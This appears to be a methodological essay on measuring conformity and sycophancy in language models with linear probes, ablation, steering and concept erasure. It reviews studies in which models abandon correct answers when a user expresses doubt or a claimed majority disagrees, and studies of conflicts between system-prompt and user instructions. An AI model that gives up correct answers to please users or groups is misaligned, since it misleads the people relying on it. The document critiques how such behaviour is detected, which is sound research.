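Repeated sampling matters because a model's answers vary even when nothing influences them. Suppose a model answers B 30 per cent of the time, with or without the message. If we compare one run without the message to one run with it, the model will appear to switch to B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of cases. With 100 runs of each, the difference between the two shares of B answers has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

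With open models, a researcher can read the probability of each answer. Hu and Qu used these probabilities to measure how far the model shifted toward the asserted answer. The average shift was 0.21 for a wrong answer repeated without a speaker and 0.37 for one from an expert panel. Such a graded label can be more informative than a yes-or-no label. On a question with two options, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the preferred answer, but a much larger rise from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't.

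### Changes that the group did not cause

Asking a model a second time can also change its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation with the user's opinion deleted and everything else unchanged, including the request to answer again. They subtracted the rate at which answers changed in this control from the rate at which they changed when the opinion was included.

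Huang and Zhang also sampled 21 answers to each moral question beforehand. When the conversation contained an answer that the model rarely gave, an opposing opinion raised the rate of switching by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models. The exact wording of the pressure hardly mattered. They conclude that in most of these switches the model was returning to its usual answer rather than deferring to the user, which is a further problem with using a change of answer as the label.

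Checking the baseline answer more than once reduces this problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both in the original form and with the options swapped. But a model that is right 80 per cent of the time would pass two independent checks 64 per cent of the time. Even a model that gives the same answer 21 times could still have a 13 per cent chance of giving a different one.

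The message can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the group. In a smaller experiment on two models, Hu and Qu found that a single unattributed assertion of a wrong answer overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, while an assertion from one named speaker overturned 51.3 per cent. A third version of each prompt should therefore assert the same answer without mentioning a group.

Some changes of answer involve new reasoning. On arithmetic problems, pressure often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and Huang and Zhang found that it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and a contrary opinion made it abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. A label that records only the switch would not distinguish between these behaviours.

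### Which instruction the model obeys

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained probes on a behavioural label in a setting that included consensus. The prompts gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a task and two incompatible instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. In one framing, the first instruction came from the system prompt, where a developer sets rules, and the second came from the user. In the other three, both were in the user's message, but one had more social weight because it came from a CEO rather than an intern, *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or a majority rather than a minority. The majority's instruction came after a stock phrase, "Over 90% of professionals in a recent industry survey reported doing this:".

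About 120,000 prompts covered five types of constraint (language, word count, sentence count, whether to use a keyword, and how often to use one). The label recorded whether the response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. Probes on the last prompt token predicted this label with an AUC above 0.89 in every framing, and most of the improvement across layers came before about layer 10.

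The presence of the stock phrase alone can't explain this result, because the phrase occurs in every consensus prompt. But the label records which instruction the model followed, not whether the consensus changed its behaviour. Suppose the model tends to write long answers. It will then follow the majority when the majority asks for ten sentences, but not when the majority asks for fewer than five. A probe could predict this from the type of constraint and which instruction carries the phrase, even if the consensus had no effect on the model's behaviour. Zeng reports no text-only baseline and no test on a constraint type left out of training, either of which would help to assess this explanation.

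The AUC is also less impressive than it looks. It is a micro-average, which pools the scores for all three classes and measures how often the score of a correct class exceeds that of an incorrect one. Suppose 80 per cent of responses obeyed the higher-ranked instruction and 10 per cent fell into each of the other classes. A classifier that ignored the activations and gave every prompt the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have an AUC of

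$$0.8 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.85$$

Zeng chose this measure because the classes were unbalanced, but does not give their sizes. The reported figures need to be compared with those of a classifier that always predicts the same class.

Zeng also trained a separate probe for each framing and compared their directions. The three social framings had similar directions, while the system–user direction was nearly perpendicular to them. This might mean that the model handles social cues differently from formal roles. However, the social prompts also share a layout, with both instructions in one message and a marker before the constraint. The same preference for long answers could produce a different probe direction when the instructions come from different roles.

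### Steering towards obedience

Zeng then tried to make the model obey system prompts by steering it, or adding a direction to its activations. The direction was the average activation for consensus prompts minus the average for system–user prompts. It therefore reflects how the two kinds of prompt differ, including the stock phrase, rather than how obeying differs from disobeying.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. It didn't make the model favour the system prompt. In one test, the system prompt contained an instruction to use the word "like" at least ten times, and the user message contained one to use it fewer than two times. With strong steering, the model used the word 20 times. With the instructions swapped, it used the word 339 times, breaking the system prompt's limit. On a question about the capital of China, steering shortened the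 answer whether the instruction to be brief came from the system prompt or the user.

That conclusion seems too generous, because the 339 uses came from a meaningless phrase repeated many times, and strong steering also made the answer about China incoherent. A random vector of the same length shortened that answer in one of the two arrangements. *Who is In Charge?* likewise reports in its conference abstract that random directions increased compliance. A few case studies can't distinguish a preference for following instructions from general disruption, so the steering results are little evidence that the probes found a signal for conformity.

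### Most people chose option C

Sood's blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* comes closer to the five-step design. Sood gave a Qwen and a Gemma model questions from an international opinion survey, with and without an attempt to influence the answer. In the consensus condition, a fixed sentence said that most people in a recent survey had chosen a particular option, such as C. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the model changed its answer to the one in the sentence.

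Sood's main purpose was to audit natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words (the readout) and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Sood trained a bag-of-words classifier on the readouts. In the headline results, its AUROC was 0.814 for the direction of the pressure and 0.992 for the model's answer, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. Evidently, knowing what a model was told and what it answered is not enough to tell whether the first caused the second.

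Linear probes on the same activations did better. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the Qwen model was swayed, all on questions not used in training. In the personal condition, a fictional person introduced themselves and stated their choice.

| Classifier | Personal opinion | Survey majority |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the readout | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
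| Words of the question alone | – | 0.614 |
| Probe on one dimension of the activation | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| Linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The probe's score of 0.859 is probably the best available evidence that a model's activations predict whether a consensus will change its answer. The consensus sentence was the same in every trial apart from the letter. The probe read the last token of the prompt, so it could not use the wording of the reply. It also predicted changes of answer much better than the question's words did.

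Still, the probe may have detected something simpler than susceptibility to a majority. The sentence backed different options in different trials, sometimes the one the model had already chosen. Those trials can't count as swayed, and they apparently remained among the unswayed ones. If every question had four options and the sentence backed each in turn, they would make up a quarter of all trials. In that case, since the sentence swayed Qwen in 23 per cent of trials, a probe that detected only whether the sentence backed the model's first answer would have an AUROC of about 0.66. Removing these trials would give a cleaner test. Sood also did not compare swayed and unswayed trials in which the model had been equally sure of its first answer.

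### Doubt from a user

A probe can still detect wording even when its label appears to be based on the model's behaviour. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then had the user express doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They labelled each example by whether the model changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one. The study did not involve a group, but it correctly kept the pressure similar in every example.

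In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15. This would be remarkable if the probe had predicted the change before the second answer began, but Genadi and colleagues don't specify which token it read. In their example of the two classes, the conversations are identical up to the second answer, so the activations up to that point must be identical too. A probe could therefore distinguish the two only by reading the second answer, which begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!" in one and "I understand your doubt" in the other.

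Attention heads move information between tokens, and the heads whose probes did best attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apologetic phrases. This pattern is also consistent with a probe that detects an apology the model has already begun. Baez and colleagues' text-only classifier did almost as well as their probe on a similar task with Gemma.

Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect the behaviour. Moving selected heads away from the sycophancy direction reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned, from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent in Llama. With random directions, the shares were 45.1 and 42.7 per cent. The reduction in Llama is much larger than with random directions, but the experiment tested yielding to a doubtful user, and the same direction might have no effect on yielding to a unanimous group.

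### Hard questions and easy questions

Keeping the message constant removes its wording as a confound but introduces question difficulty as another. The examples now differ mainly in their questions, and Zhu and colleagues found that models tend to conform more when they are uncertain. A probe could therefore predict changes of answer just by detecting difficult questions.

In an invented dataset of 100 hard and 100 easy questions, the model switches to the group's answer on 80 per cent of the hard ones and 10 per cent of the easy ones.

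| | Answer changed | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 80 | 20 |
| Easy questions | 10 | 90 |

A probe that detects only difficulty predicts that the model will change its answer to every hard question and to no easy one. It is right in 80 + 90 = 170 of 200 cases, so its accuracy is 85 per cent, and its AUROC is also about 0.85. Yet it would give each question the same score if the prompt contained no consensus.

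Linear probes can detect a question's difficulty from a model's activations before the model starts to answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used them to predict how hard people find a question, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The correlation was lower, at 0.40 to 0.64, for predicting the model's own success rate. The probes did better than baselines based on word statistics and length, so a consensus probe that beats a text-only baseline may still be detecting difficulty.

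Difficulty matters more in some experiments than in others. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more when the model's baseline answers were fairly evenly split than when they all agreed. But in Hu and Qu's experiments, initial confidence predicted answer changes with a median AUROC of only 0.62, and a repeated wrong answer overturned more than half of the answers that had a probability above 0.99. The invented example is more extreme than some real data. Researchers should report how well baseline confidence alone predicts the label in their own dataset, because the probe has to do better than that.

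### Comparing answers at equal confidence

The remedy is to compare changed and unchanged answers for which the model was equally confident beforehand. A researcher can sort the questions into bands by the baseline probability of the group's answer, calculate the probe's AUROC $A_b$ in each band $b$, and combine the results as

$$A = \frac{\sum_b m_b\, k_b\, A_b}{\sum_b m_b\, k_b}$$

where $m_b$ is the number of changed answers in the band and $k_b$ the number of unchanged ones. In the invented example, the difficulty probe gives every question in a band the same score, so $A$ is 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading here, since the probe is still right on 80 per cent of the hard questions and 90 per cent of the easy ones.

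Matching by difficulty reduces the number of usable pairs. The example contains 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs of a changed and an unchanged answer, but only 80 × 20 + 10 × 90 = 2,500 of them match in difficulty. The rest can't help to distinguish conformity from difficulty.

The baseline probability has to be precise, because two answers that a model never gives when alone can still differ greatly in probability. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had GPT-6 Sol choose a word for how trigonometry problems made a student feel. In 100 trials without other participants, it never picked "anxiety" or "excitement" over "dread". After five participants had backed "anxiety", it picked that word 96 per cent of the time, but five votes for "excitement" had no effect. On average, ten participants shifted the models' choices by 30 points towards words close in meaning to the models' favourite and by 0 points towards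 words far from it. A probe could therefore predict the change of answer by detecting whether the group's answer makes sense. With open models, matching on log-odds would separate many of these cases, because log-odds distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

Another option is to remove the nuisance variable from the activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length. It fits a regression on the training data that predicts each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then trains the probe on what is left over. The same method would work with baseline log-odds, but it removes only linear effects. If a number in the activation is high for both very easy and very hard questions, some information about difficulty will remain.

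The strictest comparison uses the same question throughout, which can affect the result. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a baseline using features of the question predicted the model's correctness across questions about as well as the model's activations did, but the activations still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question.

A probe that reads the last prompt token can't distinguish repeated runs of the same prompt, because the activation there is the same whether or not the sampled answer follows the group. The prompt has to vary, for example in the order of the options. If some orders lead the model to follow the group and others don't, the researcher can train the probe on some questions and test whether it ranks those orders above the others on a new question. Comparing orders of the same question keeps difficulty nearly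 constant, but the position of the group's answer becomes a possible cue and needs balancing too.

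## What can ablation and steering add?

Edits to the text show what the probe's score depends on. Ablation removes the direction that the probe found from the model's activations, and steering adds it. These changes can also show whether the model's answer depends on that direction.

### Editing the text

Deleting "everyone agrees that" from "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" removes both the phrase and the claim of consensus. The probe's score should fall whichever of the two it detects, so this test can't distinguish them. Changing only one of them can, either by paraphrasing the sentence to keep the claim without the phrase, or by negating the claim while keeping the phrase and most of the other words.

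The table shows the scores predicted by the two-feature model. If $c$ is the cue and $z$ is the content, the cue probe's score is $9c+z$ and the content probe's score is $c+9z$.

| Edit | Resulting text | Cue probe | Content probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | 10 | 10 |
| Delete the phrase | "The bridge is safe" | −10 | −10 |
| Paraphrase it | "Nobody disputes that the bridge is safe" | −8 | 8 |
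| Negate it | "Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" | 8 | −8 |
| Turn the claim into a plan | "Everyone agrees to check that the bridge is safe" | 8 | −8 |

If the features' effects add up, the drops in score also measure how much the probe relies on each feature. For the cue probe, the paraphrase lowers the score by 18 and the negation by 2, which add up to the drop of 20 from deletion. A real probe's results will probably be between those in the two columns. If its two drops don't add up to the drop from deletion, it may be responding to something else, such as the length of the text.

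Each edit needs several versions, because "nobody disputes" and "not" add new words to the text. The paraphrases should come from phrase families absent from the training texts. Kumar and colleagues suggest such text pairs as a possibly safer alternative to removing a concept from the activations. A good pair changes the feature and leaves the rest of the text alone, but the pairs cover only the aspects of the feature that their writer thought to vary.

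Researchers can make the same edits to the group's message in a conformity experiment. If the model switches to B as often after "Nobody disputes that the answer is B" as after "Everyone agrees that the answer is B", but the probe's score is much lower for the first message, then the score depends on a difference between the messages that doesn't affect the model's answer.

### Removing one direction

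The simplest ablation of an activation $h$ is a projection. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

$h \cdot u$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies along $u$, and subtracting $(h \cdot u)u$ removes that component. If $u$ is the probe's own direction, the probe then gives every text the same score, but this follows from the formula and is not evidence about the model.

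Researchers therefore let the model continue from $h'$ and see whether its behaviour changes. They often take a large change to mean that the model needed what the probe detected, and no change to mean that it did not. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the information may still be there.

Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice in its activation, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first number but doesn't change if it uses the second, even though $y$ is still available in both cases.

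Jiang found this pattern in small models that tracked a running state, such as the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones. Refitted probes recovered the original accuracy in every case (for example, 1.000 against an original 1.000, and 0.988 against 0.987). On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, but the refitted probe was as accurate as the original. The check requires only one extra probe fit, so there is little reason to omit it.

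### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no new probe beats chance. Jiang removed all these directions from the models as they ran. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent.

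Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this way of testing whether a model uses a property. They applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing equally many random directions lowered it to 89.7 per cent. A linear probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but removing the information it used left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the effect of removal on word prediction.

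The method can also remove much more than the property it targets. To remove grammatical relations between words, it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was enough to cut accuracy to 12.3 per cent. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored performance for parts of speech but not fully for grammatical relations, which suggests that the method had removed other information along with the relations.

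*LEACE* (2023) describes a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure) that is much more economical. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. So it is enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

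Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a classifier still performed above chance. Removing the information had the largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with iterative projection.

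For a consensus probe with two classes, projecting out the difference of means makes the two averages equal, so by the theorem a single projection gives the full linear guarantee. In Jiang's example, the difference of means points along $(1, 1)$, and removing it leaves $(0, 0)$. Jiang used logistic regression, and removing the direction it finds isn't guaranteed to make the averages equal. The warning about single directions therefore applies less to difference-of-means probes, at least on the texts used to compute the direction.

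| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Projecting out one fitted probe | That probe scores every text the same |
| Iterative projection, run to the end | Newly trained linear probes of the same kind no longer beat chance |
| Projecting out the difference of means, or LEACE | No linear classifier beats a constant guess on the texts used for fitting |

None of these guarantees covers nonlinear readers, and most of a language model is nonlinear. The guarantees also may not hold on new texts. LEACE is constructed to make a probe fall to chance on the texts used to fit it, so the erasure has to be checked on other texts.

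### Removing the cue and refitting the consensus probe

These tools allow a fairly direct test of whether a consensus probe needs the phrase "everyone agrees":

1. Compute a cue direction from decoys, such as "Everyone agrees to check that the bridge is safe", and neutral texts. Neither group reports a consensus.
2. Project this direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new consensus probe on the usual training texts.
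4. Score it on held-out phrasings, such as "Nine of the ten engineers signed off on the bridge".

In the two-feature model with activations $(3c, z)$, decoys are at $(3, -1)$ and neutral texts at $(-3, -1)$. Their difference is $(6, 0)$, so projecting out that direction sets the first number to zero. The consensus texts then lie at $(0, 1)$ and the neutral ones at $(0, -1)$, and the refitted probe classifies the engineers correctly, unlike the original probe. If the model represented only the cue, all the activations would become $(0, 0)$ and the refitted probe would perform at chance.

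Success on held-out phrasings would show that the activations contain something besides this cue direction that correlates with consensus, but not that the original probe used it. To test whether it did, the researcher can apply the original probe to the ablated activations. In the example, the gap between the probe's scores for consensus and neutral texts shrinks from 20 to 2, so nine tenths of the gap came from the cue.

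If the probe fails after the cue direction is removed, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may represent cue and content in overlapping directions. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the cue shortens the content signal to 60 per cent of its original length, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Noise in real activations could easily hide the remainder.

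The test also depends on the decoys, which should again be of several kinds. A refitted cue probe should perform at chance on new decoys and neutral texts. If it doesn't, the new consensus probe could still be using the phrase.

### What removal takes along with the cue

The direction used for ablation or steering should not come from ordinary consensus and neutral texts, where consensus phrases and actual consensus occur together. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the danger with classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier may rely on them. They trained a classifier that did not rely on these words, then used iterative projection to remove information about whether the words were present from its activations.

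This should have made no difference, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation words and contradictions were correlated in the data used for removal. The probes for negation words had also picked up features of contradiction, and the projections removed both. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words. Stopping after a few projections doesn't solve the problem, because in a simpler experiment the first few made a classifier depend on an unwanted feature it had not used before.

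*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEACE has a related difficulty. If two labels are associated, making the averages equal for one of them either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the first label detectable among examples that have the same value of the second.

The two-feature model shows both effects. Suppose cue and content agree in 90 per cent of the texts, with all four combinations present. The texts with the cue then differ on average from those without it by a vector along $(3, 0.8)$. After erasing that direction, the only quantity left is proportional to

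$$z - 0.8c$$

| Text | Before erasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, with the phrase | $(3, 1)$ | 0.2 |
| Consensus, without the phrase | $(-3, 1)$ | 1.8 |
| Neutral, with the phrase | $(3, -1)$ | −1.8 |
| Neutral, without the phrase | $(-3, -1)$ | −0.2 |

The average is now zero both with and without the phrase, as LEACE guarantees. But consensus texts with the phrase still differ by 1.6 from those without it, so the phrase remains perfectly detectable among them. The gap between the two most common kinds of text has shrunk from 2 to 0.4 on the content scale.

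He and colleagues found such leftovers in image models, in tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes and on chest X-rays. Hospitals usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis tend to occur together. After LEACE had erased information about the tube, an attacker who saw only the activations did worse at detecting it than someone who knew only the diagnosis. An audit based on that comparison alone would have judged the erasure successful, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

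Their remedy is to remove the differences within each class. For consensus, this means removing one direction that separates decoys from neutral texts, and a second that separates consensus texts with the phrase from those without it. In the two-feature model, both directions are $(1, 0)$, and removing them leaves the content intact. In real activations they may differ, because "everyone agrees" could change the activations one way in a report about the bridge and another way in a plan to meet at noon. Finding the second direction requires some consensus texts without the phrase, and these must not come from the families held out for the test.

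### Testing an effect on conformity

So far the outcome has been a probe's score. To connect the direction to conformity, a researcher has to change the activations while the model answers questions, either by projecting the direction out or by steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

The strength $\alpha$ can be positive or negative. A useful test measures whether the intervention changes how often the model yields to a consensus stated in words absent from the probe's training texts. If the test reused the training phrase, a change could show only that the intervention interferes with how the model processes that phrase.

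Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of answers that match the group's view with and without the group's message, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the same shares under the intervention. The change in conformity is

$$E = (q_1 - q_0) - (p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose a model gives the group's answer to 60 per cent of questions with the message and 10 per cent without it. If an intervention lowers the first figure to 25 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, $E$ is −35 percentage points. An intervention that reduced the model to guessing among four options would give 25 per cent in both conditions, making $E$ −50 points, so the broken model would look less conformist than one that had become more independent. An intervention therefore has to keep the answers without the message nearly the same, as well as produce a large $E$.

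Before ablating or steering with the direction, it makes sense to check that it predicts anything on new questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) set such a condition in advance in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in one of four ways, including "Everyone I've asked says that's wrong." That challenge made Qwen replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 42.1 per cent of cases, and Llama in 45.1 per cent.

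The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations when it gave in and when it held out on the same question, taken at the last token before its second answer. On the data used to compute it, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 in a pilot with Qwen and 0.71 in Llama. On held-out questions, the best layers reached only 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. The same method distinguished prompts with a challenge from prompts without one with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models.

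This illustrates how different a probe for the pressure can be from a probe for yielding to it. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't test the direction's effect on behaviour because it failed their threshold of 0.70. They studied only two very small models, one token and one recipe, and they say their result does not rule out other representations of capitulation.

### Random directions and general compliance

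Almost any sufficiently large change to the activations affects a model's answers, so steering must be compared with random directions of the same length and at the same $\alpha$. The comparison needs more than one random direction because their effects can vary. In a control for a steering experiment on 20 prompts, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that one random direction raised the average score by 7.0 points, while the mean increase over three was 4.0. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares its sycophancy vectors with ten random unit vectors at the same strength. In Zeng's experiment, a random vector also had some of the effects of the intended one.

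Random directions are still a weak baseline. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so adding it mostly moves the activation in ways that ordinary texts never do. Projecting out a direction along which activations hardly vary changes almost nothing, so Jiang also used random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Directions computed from shuffled labels, or from two kinds of neutral text, would be even stronger baselines.

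A direction may also pass these controls because it affects agreement or obedience in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and asking whether it agreed. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement.

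On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, steering reduced agreement by 89 per cent. In the comparison at similar baselines, it also reduced agreement with correct statements of well-established facts by 14 per cent, so the vector affected more than sycophancy. A test using only false statements would have missed this, because the model hardly ever agreed with them even without steering.

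Buchan concludes that the vector does not push uniformly towards disagreement either, because both kinds of agreement started at about 95 per cent. But a uniform push remains possible, because the experiment's 20 answers per statement were too few to distinguish a starting rate of 95 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent. Lowering the log-odds of agreement by 4 would reduce the first rate to 26 per cent, but the second only to 95 per cent.

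A consensus experiment can use the same design. The group should give the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the intervention should not stop the model from giving correct answers when the group gives them too. Separate control prompts should contain a plain instruction ("Answer in French"), a request from one user, or a repeated wrong answer that is not attributed to anyone. If the intervention reduces compliance with all of these as much as it reduces compliance with the group, its effect has little to do with groups.

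### Why an effect does not name the concept

If the intervention passes every control, the researcher has a way to change conformity. That could be useful, but calling the direction "social consensus" is a stronger claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this distinction for steering in general. Steering identifies a control handle, while the claim that the model represents the concept requires an internal variable that the model itself uses.

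Many different directions can have the same steering effect. If the answer depends on the activation $h$ only through $r \cdot h$, steering with $v$ changes that product by $\alpha\, r \cdot v$, so adding a vector perpendicular to $r$ to $v$ makes no difference. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour in two models and for five traits.

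The aliased consensus probe has this problem. Its direction in the two-feature model is $(3, 1)$, which is mostly cue (the first number) but partly content (the second). Steering along this direction therefore affects the model's answer whether the answer depends only on the cue or only on content.

Steering with two separate directions is more informative. The phrase direction comes from decoys and neutral texts, and the content direction comes from crossed data. If only the content direction changes conformity, with both vectors at equal length and on unseen phrasings, the stock phrase can't easily explain the effect. The content direction could still represent something close to consensus, such as the apparent strength of the evidence.

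### Why no effect does not show that the information is missing

Projection may leave a second copy of the information, as in Jiang's example, or a nonlinear copy. In one of Jiang's training runs, iterative projection lowered the refitted probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model lost no accuracy. Either the model did not need the information at that layer, or it used the information in a form that no linear probe could find.

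If the researcher ablates only the last token's activation, later layers can also still read "everyone agrees" from the activations of the phrase's own tokens. *LEACE* partly addresses this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends on the method as well as on the model.

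Steering can fail even when the relevant information is clearly present in the activations. In Buchan's experiment, agreement out of deference and agreement with facts occupied largely different regions of the activation space, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both and could not target one alone. Likewise, if steering with a consensus direction has no effect on conformity, the direction may be the wrong one for steering, or it may have been applied at the wrong layer or too weakly.
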